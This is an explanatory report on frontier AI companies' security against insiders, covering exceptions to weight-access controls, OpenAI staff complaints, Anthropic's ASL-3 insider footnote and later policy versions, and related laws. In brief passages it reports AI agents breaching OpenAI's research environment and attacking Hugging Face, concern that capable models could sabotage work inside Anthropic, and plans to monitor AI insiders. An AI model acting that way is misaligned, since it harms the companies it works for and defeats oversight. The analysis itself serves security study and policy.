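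Trust can still justify a limited exemption. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from giving out information that could help someone make biological weapons, but these filters can also hinder legitimate scientists. In 2025 it described exempting vetted organisations from certain filter actions while continuing to monitor their use. Anthropic can turn the filters back on if it suspects misuse or finds a customer exceeding the agreed scope. A company could exempt its own senior engineers from some security controls on similar terms.

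### What a written exception should contain

Every exception needs one named owner who can explain why it is still necessary. If a team owns it, each member may assume that someone else is keeping track. When the owner leaves the company or changes jobs, the exception should end unless another person takes it over.

An exception's scope should identify the control, account, system and task. "Access to the research cluster" is too broad if the task concerns one model, because the holder could use the exception to reach all the other models.

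A compensating control has to address the risk that the exception creates. If a researcher is exempt from an output limit, disconnecting the machine from the network stops the researcher from copying the weights, but requiring a longer password does not. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. An exception that removes one layer leaves only the other protecting the weights, so the compensating control has to be strong enough to count as a layer itself.

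The person who approves an exception should not benefit from the work it allows. A research director who wants a result before a deadline is badly placed to judge whether a member of the team needs the weights. Security staff may be too quick to refuse, because they take the blame for a theft but not for a slow project. A company can balance these biases by requiring two approvals. A researcher from another team judges whether the work needs the access, and a security engineer judges whether the compensating control is adequate.

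An expiry date keeps exceptions from piling up. If a company grants ten a month and nobody closes any, 240 will be open after two years. If each lasts a month, about ten will be open at any time, or about 20 if owners renew half of them each time they expire. Renewal should require a new reason and a new approval, because if owners could just click "extend", temporary exceptions would soon become permanent.

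The company also needs to know how many exceptions are open and how old they are. In 2025, Anthropic was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls and improving the measurements it used to make sure that exceptions ended on time. It deserves some credit for publishing this, because any company with many controls will have some exceptions. But it didn't say how many there were or whether any involved the weights, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was.

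A count of exceptions includes only the recorded ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions, configuration errors and unintended connections. A company could compare the results of such a search with its list of approved exceptions. Any account that can skip a control but isn't on the list has an exemption that nobody approved, or one that should have ended.

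Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set stricter limits on exceptions at levels meant for more capable attackers. At their lowest level, anyone who wants to run macros (small programs inside office documents) needs a justification and a security review. At the third level, the company bans USB drives from sensitive systems except in tightly controlled and monitored cases. At the fifth, it allows no exceptions to its strict operating rules, as in RAND's SL5 benchmark for weights.

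### A request for two weeks of unrestricted access

Suppose an interpretability researcher at a company that follows SL3 wants to find out why a new model sometimes gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly. The researcher asks for two weeks of unrestricted read access to the weights through their own program on the research cluster.

The company cannot grant this request as written and still meet SL3, which bars even authorised users from reading the weights directly. Shortening the period would not help much, because someone with a fast connection could copy the model within hours.

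A reviewer should therefore ask what the researcher plans to do each day. For example, the researcher might need a week to write and test the program, several days to record which parts of the model are active during 1,000 questions, and three days to switch parts of the model off by hand and investigate anything odd.

The researcher can write and test the program on a public model, without access to the company's weights. The recording can run on a server with limited output, where the raw data stays. Downloading 100 charts of 100 kilobytes each takes 25 hours at RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour. The charts total 10 megabytes, which fits within even a strict quota of 17 megabytes a month.

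The three days of manual work are harder to accommodate because the researcher doesn't know in advance which weights to examine. If the company has an isolated room, the researcher can work there without an exception, but has to be one of the 50 people SL3 allows to work this way.

If the company has no such room, it has to delay this part of the research or grant a real exception. It could disconnect a group of machines that already hold the model and let the researcher use them from a locked office with a colleague present. The table compares that arrangement with the original request.

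| | What the researcher asked for | What the company grants |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Any research on the model | Tracing the cause of the false answers |
| Access | Every weight, from the research cluster | Every weight, on machines disconnected from all networks |
| Time | 14 days, day and night | Three working days, with a colleague present |
| Results taken out | No limit | 5 megabytes, after a security engineer checks them |
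| Approval | The researcher's team leader | A researcher from another team and a security engineer |
| End | When the researcher has finished | Automatic on the third evening, after which engineers wipe the machines |

The makeshift arrangement is weaker than a proper isolated room because the company may have no guards trained to search people for phones and memory cards. The company should record that it did not fully meet SL3 during those three days, instead of describing the exception as compliant.

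If the researcher says the work is urgent because the company is about to release the model, that is a reason to postpone the release. The company should understand the false answers before selling the model if they are dangerous enough to justify exposing the weights.

After the exception ends, the security engineer should check that no account, program or copy remains, and ask the researcher which parts of the access were useful. Repeated exceptions are often the best evidence that a control doesn't suit the work. If three more researchers make the same request within a few months, the company needs a permanent isolated room.

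### Why staff work around the rules

Many people who find a rule too burdensome never ask for an exception. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended heavily on the drawbacks and benefits they experienced or expected from complying.

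Beautement and colleagues concluded that people will put only so much effort into complying, and that compliance declines beyond that point. They called this amount of effort a compliance budget, and argued that an organisation should use it where compliance matters most. Suppose an engineer will spend 20 minutes a day on security tasks. If password changes and slow laptop scans take 15 minutes, only five remain for access requests. The engineer may then start avoiding the requests, although they protect the weights far better than the password changes do.

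*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a larger study by some of the same researchers, analysed interviews with 126 employees about their reasons for breaking policy and identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Later research at University College London, described in *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020), uses economics to explain why busy employees settle for a security choice that seems good enough. Finding the best one takes time they don't have.

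These studies rely largely on employees' explanations of their own behaviour, and 17 interviews cannot show how common workarounds are. The studies also do not establish how administrators or executives behave. Administrators probably understand the risks better than most staff, but they have more ways to avoid a rule. If a login is too slow, an ordinary employee may borrow a colleague's password, but an administrator can change the login settings for everyone, and an executive can ask someone else to do so.

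The research suggests that a slow exception process is a security weakness. If a decision takes three weeks and the work is due on Friday, some engineers will work around the rule. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for enforcing policies through software wherever feasible, so that they don't depend on people remembering instructions. This removes many opportunities to ignore a rule, but an employee with a deadline may still look for a system the software doesn't cover. A company should therefore track how long it takes to answer requests as well as how many exceptions are open.

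At OpenAI, changes that staff made to research tools for convenience may have become unrecorded exemptions. Three people told Reuters, in a November 2026 report republished by NDTV, that staff often modified internal tools for their work, including the sandboxes in which they tested models, and that OpenAI did not always check the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

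### Speed and openness at OpenAI

Staff complained about more than the sandboxes. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that some staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board, beginning before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

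Much of the concern was about a monorepo, a shared repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and the monorepo does not contain the model weights. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

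By 2025, OpenAI had restricted access to some projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, describes "information tenting", in which employees may work only on projects for which they have specific clearance. While OpenAI was developing the o1 model, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection. This is a good way to handle exceptions because a system stays offline if everyone forgets about it.

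These rules don't necessarily contradict the staff's complaints, because a company can guard a few projects closely and still leave a lot of other material open to anyone who can read its code.

*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used a flaw in OpenAI's community forum to reach the company's monorepo in less than 72 hours. They took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and got into the repository through one employee's coding environment. They proposed a single harmless change and stopped, without reading the source code. The break-in supports the complaint about broad access, since one employee's account was enough to reach a repository covering many projects, but it does not show that the researchers could have reached the weights.

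In 2023 a hacker obtained details about GPT-4, and OpenAI tried to reassure people by saying that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. But this also means that anyone who broke into one suitable account could see whatever OpenAI shared in those channels. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

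Openness has benefits. AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their methods freely, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. A shared repository also lets engineers and AI agents work across projects. Plumb distinguishes between the code an agent can read and the code it can change or merge. A company could let most staff read ordinary code but require approval to change anything that touches the weights. Read access still carries risk, though. The LastPass intruder used stolen source code to plan a second attack.

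Competition makes it harder to slow down for security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

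Better monitoring might have caught OpenAI's models sooner when they later attacked Hugging Face, but the emails don't prove that it would have. The emails show that staff who ask for stronger controls may need a proper process as much as staff who ask for weaker ones. If executives reject a warning to save time, they accept a risk, and the company should record who accepted it, why, and until when.

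The dispute is partly about ideas, which are much harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can give away an important training technique in a short conversation. Such techniques are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. For language models, that amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with enough chips and skilled staff could use a stolen technique to improve many models, rather than getting just the one that stolen weights provide.

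Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. At the second of their five levels, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third adds formal access lists for each project and software to enforce them. At the fourth, encryption separates the projects, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. They describe this last rule as particularly difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company that adopted it without accepting this drawback would soon receive many requests for exceptions.

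The 20 experts who contributed to the study disagreed about whether strong security measures protected a particular organisation enough to justify the harm to its productivity and culture. Neither side generally denied the need for strong security or its drawbacks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow a company to protect its weights at a higher level than its ideas, for example level four for weights and level two for ideas. This seems a sensible compromise for many AI developers. Researchers can discuss a method without being able to copy the model, so an open research culture is a weak reason for exemptions from controls on the weights. The compromise makes less sense for a company mainly worried about a state with plenty of computing power, which may learn more from the methods than from any one model.

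### Who can refuse a chief executive

An ordinary exception process depends on the approver being able to say no. If the chief executive phones an administrator and asks for a copy of the weights to show an investor, the administrator may find it hard to refuse, because both the administrator's career and the security chief's may depend on the chief executive.

A caller who sounds like an executive may be an impostor using a computer-generated voice. If no executive can get a copy of the model weights by phone, an impostor can't get one by imitating an executive. This may make a chief executive who dislikes being refused more willing to accept the rule.

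RAND proposes giving the security team at SL4 "unreasonable" power to resist pressure from developers, product managers and leaders. The team should have a veto, "formally and in practice", over decisions about networks, products and the working environment that could weaken security, even when those decisions matter commercially.

A veto works only if the security chief can use it without losing their job. RAND does not explain how to ensure this. One option is to require the board's consent before the chief executive can dismiss the security chief or cut the security team's budget. The board should also hear about any attempt to overrule a refusal, without relying on the chief executive to report it.

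Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. This arrangement gives security the backing of a senior leader. But a president is also responsible for products and deadlines, and the employees did not say whose view prevailed when Brockman and Stuckey disagreed.

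OpenAI has a body above its executives, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before each new stage of development or use. The committee may oversee the resulting decisions. However, these reviews concern models, and OpenAI does not say there that the committee would rule on an executive's request for access to the weights.

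Staff also need a way to report a company leader they suspect. RAND's SL3 benchmark provides a way to report security risks to the company's leaders, which doesn't help if a leader is the risk. At SL4, RAND addresses this by adding a way to report outside the company, for example to the FBI. The company's instructions should name a contact and explain what employees may disclose, because those who have signed confidentiality agreements may otherwise be afraid to call.

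Fear of losing a job can discourage internal warnings too. Newser's *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets* describes an OpenAI manager who told the board in a memo that the company was not doing enough to stop states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired the manager but said the concerns were not the reason. Whatever the reason, colleagues who know only about the memo and the firing may keep quiet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at their second level, well below the levels meant to stop capable states.

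Most AI companies probably do not yet meet SL4 as a whole. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, but acknowledged that companies do not publish this. A company could still give its security team a veto and its staff an outside contact this month, because neither requires SL4's special hardware.

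A security team with too much power can also do damage. It might block an urgent repair or safety research, and an intruder who controlled its accounts would have its authority. The company can limit the danger from an intruder by separating the power to refuse requests from the power to grant them. If one security engineer can stop a request but several people must approve it, a mistaken or malicious engineer can delay work but cannot release the weights. The chief executive could also be allowed to refuse requests but not to grant access alone.

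## Which insiders AI companies' security standards cover

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. After the change, Anthropic no longer claimed that the standard would stop employees who could get access to the systems that process model weights. The standard is a tier of protection for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time eight days after changing the footnote.

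### Basic and sophisticated insiders

The standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal model weights. Its policy named criminal and politically motivated hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with the resources or backing of a state.

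The new footnote divided the employees into two groups. A basic insider does not have "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but the standard excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the table, "covered" means the standard claimed to protect the weights from that attacker.

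| Attacker | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers and corporate espionage teams | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | Covered | Excluded |
| Employee compromised by a state | Excluded only if "highly sophisticated" | Excluded |
| State programme that specifically targets Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded |

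Anthropic's terms "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are misleading because they depend on access rather than skill. An expert hacker in the finance department would be a basic insider, while a new researcher who can request two hours of access would be a sophisticated one. The definitions also overlap, since an engineer who has no access today but could request it tomorrow fits both. Anthropic presumably meant to count that engineer as sophisticated.

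On that reading, replacing standing access with temporary access does not shrink the excluded group. If 40 engineers hold permanent access and the company starts making them request it for each task, its promise still doesn't cover any of the 40.

On its policy web page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision". In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's refusals, than through theft. It therefore concluded that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model made little difference to the risk.

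The second reason concerned models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, which also needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic's main worry about these models was that they would sabotage work inside the company, which they could do without being stolen.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because, even if few employees could steal the weights, one who posts them online gives everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic's argument works only if theft by any of those employees is also very unlikely, which depends on how many there are and how well the controls restrain them.

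### Ryan Greenblatt's criticism

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections. Greenblatt's main objection was that outsiders could not tell how many employees Anthropic had excluded. The policy gave no number and did not explain what counts as a system that processes weights. Greenblatt guessed that the exclusion covered anyone who could work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff.

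The meaning of the phrase changes the number of sophisticated insiders at the invented company described earlier, where 49 people could reach the weights. If it means only the people who can read the weights, there are 5. If it also covers the 8 storage administrators and the 30 engineers who can change the software that runs the model, there are 43. The other 6 people run the login system. They might count as basic insiders because they have no access to the weights' systems, although they could gain that access by resetting a colleague's login.

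Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised criminals without protecting itself against its own engineers, because criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. A hardware key keeps a criminal out of an engineer's account only until the criminal's software is running on the engineer's laptop. From then on the criminal can do nearly everything the engineer can, so security that wouldn't stop the engineer probably wouldn't stop the criminal either. This seems to be Greenblatt's best argument, because it shows that excluding some insiders from the standard also weakens its promise to protect against outsiders, which Anthropic had not changed.

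Another objection concerned the range of models ASL-3 had to protect. The 2025 policy required a stronger security standard only when a model could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI progress, so ASL-3 had to be adequate for every model up to that point. Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to weaker security where the worry was amateurs making weapons. But a model that can speed up AI research is valuable to competitors and governments, who might steal it and use it less carefully.

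The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one. The policy required ASL-3 protections as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed them. If the company was not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were not enough, it had to delete the weights. Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic might have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep.

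Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic made the change "quietly", which is only partly fair. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, and the company published the new text with the differences marked. Outsiders could see exactly which words had changed, but no public source establishes what prompted the change. Greenblatt also thought that a temporary lapse would not matter much with the models of the time, and that other companies' security commitments were worse.

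### Controls on staff without a promise to stop them

The employees Anthropic excluded still had to follow its access rules. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. The list included the two-party control described earlier, which was in place when the company activated the standard. Anthropic also planned to give researchers tools that did not give them the weights directly, plant fake weights as traps, and hire outside experts to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders.

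The exclusion changed what Anthropic claimed about those controls. Before 14 May, if an engineer had requested access, obtained a colleague's approval and then stolen the weights, Anthropic's security would have fallen short of its standard. After that date, the same theft would fall outside the standard, so Anthropic could keep the controls without claiming that they would stop it.

This matters to outsiders because they cannot inspect the controls. They can read a company's claims and, if it allows independent tests, learn whether those claims held. Suppose a testing firm tries to steal a model three times: from outside the company, with an ordinary office worker's account, and with a researcher's account that can request access to the weights. If only the third attempt succeeds, the company would fail a standard that covers all employees but could truthfully report that it met the revised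 ASL-3 standard.

The change also gave employees weaker grounds for reporting security problems. Greenblatt pointed out that staff can judge their company's security by considering how easily they could steal the weights themselves. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to investigate reports of noncompliance and to protect the people who made them. Before the change, an engineer who noticed an easy way to copy the weights could have reported it as a violation of the policy. Afterwards, the engineer could still raise it as a concern, but Anthropic could reply that it had never promised to prevent that kind of copying.

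Openly excluding some insiders is still better than making a promise that a company cannot keep. The exclusion would be more useful if Anthropic also published roughly how many people it covers and whether testers using those people's accounts had managed to take the weights. Outsiders would have little reason to worry about the footnote if it covered 20 people and testers had repeatedly failed, but if it covered 2,000 and no one had run tests, the promise to stop everyone else would be worth much less.

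### Employees of cloud providers

Six months later, a dispute began over whether the promise covered people at the companies that rent computers to Anthropic. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced that they would also run in Microsoft's. A critic argued that this breached Anthropic's own policy.

The argument began with the attackers the standard covered, which included corporate espionage teams. The standard made no exception for teams at these three companies, which also compete with Anthropic. The policy required Anthropic to document how its models met the standard even in a partner's environment. If a senior executive at a provider ordered a team to take the weights, the team could reach the machines and alter the records of who had entered the building. A skilled team with unlimited physical access could then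 probably extract the weights while the machines were using them.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it ran its models, with no exception for cloud providers. The same official later said briefly that the May change dealt with the critic's concern. A second Anthropic employee agreed that the scenario was outside the policy, and counted people at cloud providers as insiders. The employee cited a US government web page on insider threats, which seemed to support extending "insider" beyond a company's own staff.

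The critic and several people the critic had consulted had taken "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic. The policy's wording partly supports each side. It lists "internal employees" among the attackers and attaches the footnote about insiders to those words, which suggests that insiders are staff. But the footnote defines insiders by their access to systems, and a technician at a data centre has that kind of access.

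The discussion then distinguished authorised access to the weights from access to the systems that process them. The second employee had been thinking of people with the first kind, and did not know why the policy referred to systems instead. A data-centre manager may be able to open the rack that holds a server, and so have access to the machine in one sense, without permission to read the weights or anything else on it.

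Each interpretation creates a problem for Anthropic. If sophisticated insiders are people with access to the machines, the exclusion covers the data-centre manager and many others. The critic put the total at 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. If sophisticated insiders are only those with authorised access to the weights, the group is much smaller, but it leaves out the manager. The promise to stop corporate espionage teams then applies to any team the manager works with. The second employee thought such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but was not personally confident of this.

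An outsider needs to know which group Anthropic means, because the difference in size changes how much protection the promise offers. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the invented figure used earlier for two-party control. The chance that at least one person is compromised is then 9.5% in a group of 100 and about 92% in a group of 2,500. Most people in the larger group would also need to defeat technical barriers before they could copy anything, so the 92% is not the chance of a theft.

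Those barriers may be strong. A defender of the cloud providers cited Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gap in it. The critic replied that a login system cannot protect against someone who takes the machine apart, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to do to resist physical attacks. RAND found in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet protect against such attacks, which supports the critic.

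Nobody in the dispute thought such a theft likely. The critic guessed about a 6% chance that any of the three providers would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. A company caught stealing from a customer would face criminal charges and lose the trust of its other customers. Anthropic therefore had a reasonable case for not designing ASL-3 around this threat, but a much weaker case for expecting readers to know this from the policy. The second employee promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

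### Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic removed the disputed wording when it rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had found lists of required controls too rigid for planning future protections, so it instead described what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its models and which attackers the argument should address. It dropped the list of attackers that ASL-3 did and did not cover, along with the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders. The new text does not define an insider or specify how cloud providers' staff are classified, so the dispute remains unresolved.

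Version 3.0 also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company would not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It explained that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Those protections came with no promise to stop sophisticated insiders, so this commitment does not restore one.

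The strongest language about insiders is in the recommendations for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Developers of such AI should be able to argue convincingly that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not gain much help in causing a catastrophe. This recommendation includes the controls on chief executives mentioned earlier, which are meant to prevent actions such as giving a dangerous task to a less restricted internal version of a model or secretly modifying a model. A separate recommendation covers weight theft and would probably require security roughly equal to RAND's SL4.

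Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is more modest. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it will collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

Such logs could reveal that an executive had bypassed a control, but they might not prevent the bypass. The plan also includes ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and public progress reports reviewed by an outside expert.

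Anthropic would go beyond this plan in two situations. If it had, or was about to have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument along the lines of the industry recommendations. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could already make that argument, it would delay its own work until its protections matched or exceeded theirs. Neither situation seems likely at present. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and a single careless competitor would rule out the second situation.

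A third commitment could matter sooner. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily a delay. A rival that introduced and published effective limits on its own chief executive would therefore put some pressure on Anthropic to do the same.

None of the four revisions between February and July changed the recommendation about insiders. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic had previously promised unredacted copies of those reports to all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 people. Anthropic said it reduced the number because the company had grown and it needed to restrict very sensitive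 information. The change helps protect against insiders, but it also leaves fewer employees able to check whether the company's public account of its security is accurate.

### The research threshold and what follows from it

Anthropic has since decided that it has reached the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 with the American financial regulator, in which Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

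By Anthropic's own assessment, the recommendation about insiders with maximal access therefore now applies to developers in its position, but it is still only a recommendation. According to the filing, the company is "evaluating the implications" of the decision, and further reports will follow.

The 2025 policy set a firmer requirement at a similar threshold. If AI dramatically accelerated progress, Anthropic had to have at least ASL-4 security, which would protect weights from theft by states. Anthropic had not yet specified the measures, but it listed compromising insiders among the methods states use, so the standard would almost certainly have had to cover employees. The policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protections, but the company would have had to justify doing so. The new policy does not impose that security obligation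 in the first place.

The decision might also affect outside review. The current policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one it concludes has crossed the research threshold. Because it based its November decision on expectations and not on a particular model, it could argue that no existing model yet triggers the requirement. It has still sought some outside review. Zinner reports that the evaluation organisation METR examined the research section of the August report with access to the unredacted text, but that section covered the pace of progress and not the protection of weights.

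Anthropic has strengthened its security without changing the wording on insiders in its security standard. In November 2026 it postponed training its next model from that month to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mathur, it was not responding to any incident. Mathur presents the clusters as a defence against hackers. They may also restrain staff, depending on who can get into them and what those people can take out.

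Outside evaluators may do more to show how well Anthropic's controls work. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access like that of employees. He wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier developer. They could ask how many people can reach the weights and whether anyone, including Amodei, can skip an approval. But an evaluator who can request access to systems that process weights would also fit the 2025 definition of a sophisticated insider, so the company needs to apply the same controls to evaluators as to its own engineers.

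### OpenAI and Google

Google's framework addresses insiders more directly than Anthropic's current commitments do. Its "Security Level 2+" adds measures against insiders before a model needs the full protection of SL3. But Google does not promise RAND's specific measures, such as the limit of 20 people who can copy weights. Outsiders cannot tell whether the protection Google intends against insiders covers an administrator with full access to the storage system.

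The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a security standard for models with "High" capability and lists suitable controls, including least privilege and strong authentication. OpenAI does not specify there which employees it claims the standard can stop, as Anthropic does in its footnote. OpenAI told Reuters about its heavy investment in protection against insiders, but this does not establish whether it could stop its most privileged engineers.

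The three companies are therefore hard to rank. Anthropic attracted the most criticism for its exclusion partly because it had written one down. Critics could argue about the particular groups of people in its 2025 text, which they cannot do with a framework that mentions insiders only in general terms. The absence of an exclusion in OpenAI's vaguer framework is not evidence of stronger protection.

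### What the law requires

AI companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not prescribe any control on privileged staff, such as a second login factor or a limit on the number of administrators. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

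This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that publishes a rule that no employee may copy weights alone could break the law by exempting an executive, but it would have much more freedom to make exceptions if it promised only "appropriate access controls." SB 53 also lets companies redact their frameworks to protect their security, which is sensible for details an attacker could use but makes exemptions easier to hide. The law does protect certain employees who report serious dangers, so an engineer who sees the company break its published rules has a way to report it.

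When a law such as SB 53 sets specific definitions, Anthropic addresses them in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone who wants to know what the company is legally required to do about insiders has to read those documents as well as the policy.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before releasing a model. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law close to California's. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights, but let them choose their own controls on staff. New York gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

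The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the equipment they run on. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists controls for administrators, which the Act itself does not. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused.

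The code requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. It also lists measures that apply directly to privileged staff. Companies should run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain it. They should authorise only the people and software that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and review access at least every six months. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, which is similar to a compensating control.

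The code does not specify how much access the insider has, so a company could try to satisfy it with a goal that covers only employees without access to the weights, as ASL-3 did from May 2025. That would be hard to defend, because the code's background checks are aimed at people who have access.
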